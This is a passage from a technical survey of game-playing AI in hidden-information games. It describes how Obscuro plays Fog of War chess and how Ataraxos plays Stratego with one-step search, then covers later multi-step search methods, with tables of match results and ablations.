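1. **Sampling.** Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, which averaged 17,264 positions in a test of 1,000 games. It starts with those already in its previous search tree, then adds others at random until it has at least 256. For each added position, it assumes the opponent knows the exact position.
2. **Building the subgame.** It adds the positions from the old tree that the opponent might consider possible. As in the poker programs, the opponent can take a payment instead of entering the subgame. The payments come from the values in the previous search.
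3. **Solving.** It runs predictive CFR+ on the tree.
4. **Growing the tree.** While the solver runs, two other processor threads add new positions.
5. **Scoring.** The chess engine Stockfish 14 scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
6. **Choosing.** When time is nearly up, the tree stops growing, and the solver runs a little longer. Obscuro then picks from the moves with the highest probabilities.

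The growing step adapts the search from Student of Games, in which both players explore. In Obscuro, one player explores while the other follows its current strategy, so the search never adds positions that both players would avoid. The players swap roles after each step. Half the time, the exploring player picks at random among the moves that its current strategy plays with nonzero probability. Otherwise it uses a form of AlphaZero's PUCT rule.

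Zhang and Sandholm proved that with unlimited time, the average strategy from this procedure still approaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof covers only how the tree grows, not the effect of dropping positions. Obscuro also plays the solver's latest strategy instead of the average. They measured how much either player could gain by changing strategy within the tree and typically found a gain of about half a pawn.

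At the end of its search, Obscuro limits the moves it can choose from, a step known as purification. If the computed strategy gives the opponent no more than the alternative payoffs, Obscuro may randomise among up to three moves. Otherwise it always plays the most likely one. Any other move must also have kept a positive probability throughout the second half of the search, which filters out many moves that appear only because the calculation is unfinished.

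The table shows where Obscuro's main parts came from.

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| **Stockfish's evaluation** | Chess programs |
| **PUCT rule for exploring moves** | AlphaGo and AlphaZero |
| **Predictive CFR+** | Regret-based equilibrium solving |
| **Payments for not entering the subgame** | Poker programs |
| **Solving a tree while it grows** | Student of Games, which had already combined the two traditions |
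| **Dropping distant positions** | The 2021 Fog of War program |

### Open-information scores at the leaves

Obscuro gives each leaf a single value, the flaw shown by the double-scissors game. It doesn't use Brown and colleagues' remedy of letting the opponent choose among several continuations.

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledged in 2021 that their approach was not sound in theory, but gave two reasons to expect it to work in Fog of War chess. The largest part of a position's value is the balance of pieces, which both players know, and searching deeper has much the same effect as giving the opponent more continuations. In their 2026 paper, they add that the game is similar enough to ordinary chess for Stockfish's scores to be useful. For other games, they suggest learning the evaluation or adding continuations.

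These arguments seem reasonable to me, but they don't fully address bluffing. Stockfish gives no credit for a threat that the opponent can't see, so Obscuro can value a bluff only if it succeeds before the search stops. With five seconds per move, Obscuro searched to an average depth of 10.7 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

### The matches

The 2021 program used Stockfish 13 and solved its trees with linear programming. It lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the world's top-rated player at fast Fog of War chess. It often gained a large advantage and then lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

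Obscuro's results were much better. In the table, the score counts a draw as half a win.

| Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The 2021 program** | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| **Human players rated 1450 to 2006** | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| **The top-ranked human, rated 2318** | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

Obscuro ran on a six-core desktop computer for its games against humans. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, which was the most popular time limit on chess.com. The researchers excluded another 17 games against the lower-rated players for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose.

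The match against the top-ranked player took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. Equal players would produce a result at least this one-sided about 1.2% of the time, so Obscuro was very probably stronger. But with only 20 games, its true winning rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The match also gave one person little time to look for the kind of weakness that trained opponents found in KataGo.

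### What made Obscuro stronger

Zhang and Sandholm changed one part of Obscuro at a time and played the full version against the result, with five seconds per move.

| Change | Full version's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **A simple evaluation instead of Stockfish's** | 81.9% | 1,000 |
| **No purification** | 70.2% | 1,000 |
| **Frozen strategies, as in 2021** | 58.0% | 1,000 |
| **Both players explore** | 53.3% | 10,000 |
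| **Equal weight on each of the opponent's situations when re-solving** | 53.3% | 10,000 |

The simple evaluation counts only each side's pieces and the squares each side can see. Replacing Stockfish's evaluation with it weakened the program more than any other change, so knowledge from ordinary chess helps a lot even in the fog. The version with the simple evaluation still scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, because its better search more than made up for the much cruder evaluation.

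Another version of Obscuro kept Stockfish and the growing tree but lacked the other four improvements. It scored 72.6% against the 2021 program, compared with 85.1% for the full version. Much of the progress since 2021 therefore came from replacing linear programming and the old way of expanding the tree.

The large benefit of purification is surprising in a game where players have to randomise. Purification probably helps so much because many of the low-probability moves are errors left by an unfinished calculation, as they were in DeepNash. It also makes Obscuro's moves more predictable, which an opponent who studied it could exploit. The test can't measure this weakness because the opponent was another copy of Obscuro, which doesn't look for it.

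More thinking time helped, but by less and less. With each doubling from a sixteenth of a second to half a second, the version with more time scored 56% to 57% against the version with less. The score was about 54% for each of the next two doublings and about 52% for each doubling from two seconds to sixteen. In total, 256 times as much thinking time added roughly 240 Elo points.

### Assumptions and limits

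Obscuro plays towards an equilibrium and doesn't model its opponent. Zhang and Sandholm describe an endgame in which Obscuro, slightly behind, gave up a rook to draw out the enemy king, then chose at random between two bishop moves, one of which would win immediately. This wins half the time against any opponent, but a quieter move would probably win more often against a weak one.

Playing this way sometimes leads to quick losses. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because one player failed to guard against an unseen queen attacking its king. The researchers think most or all of these games were consistent with good play, much as good poker players sometimes get caught bluffing.

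Obscuro's search treats positions more than one step beyond the player's own information set as irrelevant, and its leaf scores are computed as if everything were visible. Both assumptions are false, so no theorem limits how much an opponent could win against it. But Obscuro needs no blueprint for the whole game and no training beyond what went into Stockfish.

The search needs a complete list of the positions that fit what the program has seen. This list usually fits in memory in Fog of War chess but would be far too long in Stratego. Zhang and Sandholm called Fog of War chess the largest turn-based game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program had reached superhuman performance. Stratego is now the largest, since Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, reached superhuman play by sampling hidden pieces from a neural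 network instead of listing every arrangement.

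## 2022 to 2026: belief sampling and search in Stratego

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on their side of the board, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy flag. DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, played without search, and the best human players could still beat it.

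On each move, Ataraxos searches by sampling a few possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces and using them to improve only its current decision.

### Search as one more step of training

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of update equivalence in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*. A self-play learning rule repeatedly turns the current policy, πₜ, into a slightly different one, πₜ₊₁. A search is "update-equivalent" to the rule if, at every information set, a search that starts from πₜ plays each action with the same probability as πₜ₊₁ would. Such a search does one more step of training, but only for the decision the player faces.

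For a rule that learns from the average result of each action, the search works as follows.

1. It samples a history from the player's information set, with the probability that the current policy gives it.
2. It tries every legal action from that history and plays out the rest of the game with the current policy on both sides.
3. It repeats this until time runs out, and averages the results for each action.
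4. It applies the learning rule once, using those averages.

As the number of samples grows, the output approaches what the training step would have produced. In 1996, TD-Gammon's author Gerald Tesauro and a colleague noticed a special case, in which the rule always switches to the action with the best average. The search then plays random games from the current position and picks the action that did best.

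This kind of search doesn't need the common-knowledge set because it changes the strategy only at the player's current information set. In the numbers game from Fog of War chess research, a player who has learned that n is 50 or 51 would sample only those two numbers. Solving the full subgame would involve all 100 numbers, and knowledge-limited solving would involve at least 49 to 52. Sokota and colleagues point out that in a game with no public information, the subgame is the whole game, so solving it during play would save no computation.

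The search also makes just one adjustment to the policy, based on one set of estimated averages, without solving any part of the game. If the program does this at every decision, it plays as if its whole policy had received one more training step, so the search is sound if that step improves the policy.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) doesn't fit this framework, because only its average strategy approaches equilibrium. A search that reproduced CFR's next strategy could return one of the extreme strategies CFR produces along the way, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

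### When one step is an improvement

The update rule multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × q), where q is the action's average result and η is the step size. Sokota and colleagues proved that in a fully cooperative game, where all players share the same payoff, one update with a small enough η never lowers the expected score, even if all players update at once. The proof requires every action to have a positive probability before the update.

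They tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. SPARTA and RLSearch are earlier programs that search over public beliefs.

| Method | Score, 5 cards each | Time per move | Score, 7 cards each | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 24.24 | – | 23.66 | – |
| **SPARTA, both players searching** | 24.61 | 450 s | Not feasible | – |
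| **RLSearch, both players searching** | 24.62 | 180 s | 24.18 | 310 s |
| **One-step search** | 24.62 | 2 s | 24.28 | 2 s |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so the one-step search tied with the others in the ordinary game and won in the version with more hidden cards. The earlier programs spend time checking whether their new strategy beats the old one, and usually end up playing the old one. The one-step search skips this check. The search's gain was largest at a moderate step size. With very large steps, the players' behaviour changed so much that their inferences about each other's cards became unreliable, because those inferences assumed the old policy.

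In two-player zero-sum games the same rule cycles, so the researchers used magnetic mirror descent, which also pulls the policy towards a fixed reference strategy, called the magnet. They had no proof that this version works and relied on its good results in experiments.

A single step can make a strategy more exploitable. In the double-scissors game, suppose the current policy and the magnet both give each move a probability of one third. With a step size and magnet strength of 0.5, one step changes the policy to 38% rock, 29% paper and 33% scissors, and exploitability rises from 0.33 to 0.37. Further steps spiral in towards the penalised game's equilibrium.

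The researchers tested the search on two small games in which players can't see each other's moves, three-by-three Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. They started from a policy that moves at random and sampled only ten histories. To estimate how exploitable the resulting policy was, they trained an opponent to beat it. On a scale from 0 to 100, estimated exploitability fell from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. A network trained for 10 million steps with magnetic mirror descent, and no search, was much less exploitable, at 20 and 15.

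### Training Ataraxos

Ataraxos has three transformer networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. The belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces.

The setup and move networks start from random play and learn together from self-play, without human games. Setups determine the boards that the move network plays on, and the results of those games train both networks. Sokota and colleagues found that replacing the learned setups with random ones made the program much weaker. The random setups were poor, and they also taught the move network to misjudge where an opponent's pieces would be.

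The learning rule is a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with the two penalties from magnetic mirror descent. The move network's magnet is a policy that picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random.

The main innovation is to shrink the magnet's pull and the learning steps together, which the researchers call dynamic damping. At training iteration t, the strength of the magnet penalty for the move network is

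α = 0.05 / t^0.3

The magnet's strength falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.006 after 1,000 iterations and 0.002 at the end, after roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 iterations, then falls to a twentieth of that. Early on, large steps make fast progress, and a strong magnet keeps the policy from cycling. Later, a weak magnet lets the policy get closer to the equilibrium of the real game, and small steps keep it stable.

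If the penalty shrinks too slowly, the program never reaches its full strength. If it shrinks too fast, the program improves quickly at first but soon stops randomising, which stalls its learning and often makes it easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, at most a quarter of the total. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more from the same number of games, though the researchers don't know why.

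Once the other two networks are finished, the belief network learns from their games, in which the true identity of every piece is available. It predicts the hidden pieces one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

P(all hidden pieces) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2, given piece 1) × P(piece 3, given pieces 1 and 2) × …

Sampling from these probabilities in order produces a complete arrangement. Once the network has placed the opponent's only marshal, the highest-ranked piece, it can learn not to place another. During training, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network to help it cope with people who play differently from Ataraxos.

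### Choosing a move

Ataraxos takes its opening arrangement straight from the setup network. For each move after that, it searches.

1. The belief network samples about 1,000/n arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces, where n is the number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, that is 40 arrangements.
2. Ataraxos tries every legal move against every sampled arrangement, about 1,000 combinations in total. It plays each one forward for 40 moves, counting both players' moves. The move network chooses all of them after the first.
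3. It estimates the value of the final position in each line, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and averages the estimates for each candidate move.
4. It updates its move probabilities once and picks a move at random from the result.

The new probability of move a is

π_search(a) ∝ [e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α+β))

where q(a) is the average value of the move, ρ is the magnet, π is the move network's policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. This is the magnetic mirror descent rule with a step size of 1/β. The search takes larger steps than training did, because its estimates are more accurate and a change at one position can't disturb the network's play elsewhere.

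Suppose Ataraxos has three candidate moves that the magnet treats equally. The values here are invented.

| Move | Move network's probability | Average value from search | Probability after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% | 0.10 | 32% |
| **B** | 30% | 0.13 | 67% |
| **C** | 10% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A small difference in value shifts the probabilities a lot, but Ataraxos still plays A about a third of the time. If the values are equal, the search hardly changes the policy. For example, a network that had learned the 40/40/20 equilibrium of the double-scissors game would assign all three moves a value of zero, and the search would return 39.5% rock, 39.5% paper and 21% scissors.

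The search also avoids most of the strategy fusion that affected bridge programs. In its simulated games, the move network receives only the information available to the player to move, so it can't play differently for arrangements that look the same to that player.

The table compares this search with AlphaZero's and with basic CFR.

| | AlphaZero | CFR | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it starts** | The real position | The beginning of the game, with every possible deal | Sampled arrangements that fit what the player has seen |
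| **What it explores** | A tree that grows towards promising moves | Every action at every information set | Every legal move now, then a single line of play from each |
| **How the players move during the calculation** | Both use the PUCT rule | Both use their latest strategies, which change every iteration | Both use the trained move network, which doesn't change |
| **Values at the end of each line** | Value network | Real payoffs | Value estimates from the move network |
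| **What it plays** | The most visited move | The average strategy | A random move from the updated policy |

AlphaZero's search also, in effect, penalises departures from the network's policy, but this penalty fades as the search runs more simulations. Ataraxos's penalty stays the same, and more simulations only make its estimates more accurate.

Both the belief network and the simulated games assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, which is often wrong against a real opponent. The calculation doesn't require a correct model of the opponent, because its purpose is to reproduce a training step, in which the program played a copy of itself. The assumption also means that Ataraxos won't deliberately exploit an opponent's habits.

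### How much the search adds

Sokota and colleagues measured the search under different settings on the Elo scale, with a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| **Move network alone** | 2095 | 0.004 |
| **Full search** | 2218 | 1.26 |
| **10 moves ahead instead of 40** | 2189 | 0.46 |
| **200 simulated games instead of 1,000** | 2189 | 0.50 |
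| **Beliefs that assume the opponent moves at random** | 2148 | 1.07 |
| **No magnet** | 2174 | 1.26 |
| **No penalty for leaving the move network's policy** | 1733 | 1.26 |

The full search gained 123 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of games against the network alone. The margins of error are around 20 to 45 points, so most of the smaller differences could be luck. The result in the last row is too large to be luck: without the penalty, the search was 362 points worse than no search. The researchers explain that the search then finds moves that work only against the move network's quirks and fail against other opponents.

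Search added far more in Go than in Stratego, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points. Elo gaps in the two games aren't directly comparable, partly because good Stratego players randomise and so lose more often to weaker ones. But the researchers acknowledge that an update mimicking one training step has limited room to improve on the network. They suggest borrowing from knowledge-limited solving to make better use of extra computation.

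### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and 15 Dutch championships, and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. In 2025 he played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The researchers paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program's strategy was fixed, so any weakness he found would remain in the next game.

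Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85%. If the two sides had been equally strong, its chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. That calculation assumes the games were independent, but they weren't, because Niemeijer was adapting. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* archives all 20 games online.

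At the Stratego World Championship in August 2025, attendees played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the top-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

The match is good evidence that Ataraxos is stronger than any human, but weaker evidence that it is hard to exploit, because one person with 20 games can't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as the trained adversary that beat KataGo. The games also took place at an ordinary competitive pace, 15 minutes per player plus 3 seconds per move.

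Players noticed that Ataraxos puts valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and sometimes leaves its flag in a back corner, which humans consider hard to defend. It surrounds its flag with bombs about two thirds of the time. It uses some common bluffs sparingly but tries others that people think are too risky. When it is losing, it stalls and harasses so persistently that some players find it rude. In one game against Niemeijer, it accepted a draw in the opening when pressing on would have been unfavourable.

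### Cost

Training used 16 H100 chips for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. The table compares this with DeepNash. The researchers estimated DeepNash's cost from 2025 prices and a DeepNash researcher's recollection that training took two to three months.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **Training cost** | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| **Self-play games** | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
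| **Training examples** | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion |

Much of the saving comes from a simulator that runs on graphics chips and updates millions of boards a second. Ataraxos also learned from about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the research appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026. Gabriele Farina, its senior author, told MIT News that techniques developed for poker could not have scaled to Stratego.

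### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The researchers used the same method for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, the smaller version of the game, their program played 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the program played the first three without search.

| Opponent | Search | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
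|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Axel Hangg, ranked 4th** | No | 29 | 4 | 17 | 62% |
| **Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd** | No | 36 | 2 | 12 | 74% |
| **Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st** | No | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% |
| **Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st** | Yes | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |

By the last match, Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same setup network, which should have helped him. The program still did better with search, but 50 games are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

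In Hanabi, Ataraxos set new records at every team size from two to five players. Teams did better when more players searched, which is consistent with the 2023 theorem. With five players, the share of perfect games rose from 27% with no search to 39% with one player searching and 58% with all five searching. Each policy network trained for two days on one graphics card.

In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, two players team up against a third. Search raised the program's average win against PerfectDou from 0.152 to 0.199 points a game. Nobody has proved that the method approaches an equilibrium in team games like this one, so the only evidence for it here is that it wins.

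### Taking many steps during play

In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues replaced the single step with full reinforcement learning during the game. Their program copies its trained network and keeps training the copy on simulated games that start from the current situation. After each real game it returns to the original network, because training on one situation can damage play in others.

The program's belief network generates a sequence of moves and chance events that could have led to the current situation, which makes it easier to apply to new games than a network that predicts piece types. It continues to learn during play because a change in the program's strategy changes which histories are likely.

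Taking more steps raises the risk that the copy learns to beat an opponent who doesn't exist. Poker programs handle this with a gadget game, in which the opponent can take a fixed payoff instead of entering the subgame. Writing out that game would require listing all the opponent's possible hands, so Kubicek and colleagues simulate it.

1. The belief network samples a starting history. Its probabilities depend on chance and on the program's own strategy, but not on how likely the opponent was to get there.
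2. A small temporary network, playing for the opponent, gives a probability of continuing instead of taking the payment. It sees only what the opponent would see.
3. The program plays the game to the end with its latest strategy, which gives an estimate of what continuing is worth. The payment is what the original network's value estimate gives for that situation.
4. The temporary network learns to prefer whichever is worth more. The main network learns from the game too, but with a weight equal to the probability of continuing.

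The weight matters because a hand shouldn't affect the program's strategy much if the opponent would rather take the payoff than play on with it. Like DeepStack, the program uses estimated payoffs instead of the opponent's best-response values.

### How far the magnet limits the damage

The other version of their method has no gadget. It assumes both players have followed the original strategy so far and uses that strategy as a fixed magnet.

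The modified pennies game, where matching on tails pays double, shows why this helps. Suppose the original strategy is the equilibrium, but the belief network estimates a 68% probability that player 2 has chosen heads, instead of two thirds. Heads then appears to be worth 0.68 and tails 0.64. Without a magnet, player 1 would always choose heads, and player 2 could gain two thirds of a point. With a magnet strength of 0.2, which the researchers used in their experiments, player 1 would choose heads 71% of the time, and player 2 could gain only 0.09.

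Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the magnet has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength α, solving the whole game with this penalty gives a strategy with

exploitability ≤ ε + R × √(4ε/α)

where R is the size of the largest payoff and exploitability here adds together what each player could gain. If the magnet is a perfect equilibrium, the bound is zero, so the search can't do any harm. But it grows quickly. In the double-scissors game, where R is 2, a magnet with an exploitability of 0.01 and a strength of 0.5 allows the new strategy to reach 0.58.

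The theorem has other limits. It treats a strategy as a complete plan for the game, while networks learn the probabilities at each decision separately. When the program searches only a subgame, the bound applies only within that subgame, so the strategy can become more exploitable in the full game than the formula allows. The magnet also has to stay fixed. In tests on the pennies game and rock-paper-scissors, a search that kept updating its magnet drifted towards an easily exploited strategy, while the fixed magnet and the gadget both kept exploitability low.

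### Many steps against one

The researchers next tested their methods on Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, three games small enough to measure exploitability. They started from an almost untrained network, a half-trained one and a fully trained one, and searched for up to ten seconds at every decision.

All the methods, including the one-step search from Ataraxos, improved the weak networks, and the gadget helped most. With the fully trained networks, the gadget made play slightly more exploitable in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, even with more time. Its guarantee requires an exact solution, but each short training run adds errors from the belief network, the payoffs and the sampled games. A program with a nearly perfect strategy may therefore play better without this search.

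In larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, each method played against a network trained from a different random start. For a fair comparison, that network got the same extra time on each move and used it for more training from the beginning of the game. The multi-step methods all did better than the one-step search. In Battleship, they won more than 80% of games against the opponent without search, while the one-step search gained little. The version with a fixed magnet, which is less safe in theory, often won more than the gadget. Searching only the histories that the player considers possible seemed to get worse with more time, while searching all those consistent with public information got better.

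These results suggest that a better search could make Ataraxos much stronger, but they don't show how much stronger in Stratego. Kubicek and colleagues tested the one-step method with their own networks, not Ataraxos's, and some matches had only about 300 games. They also played every simulated game to the end. Ataraxos's training games averaged about 1,300 moves, while its search stops after 40. To use many steps in Stratego, a program would probably have to stop its simulated games early and rely on estimated values. The researchers left such estimates out of their tests and suggested them as a next step.
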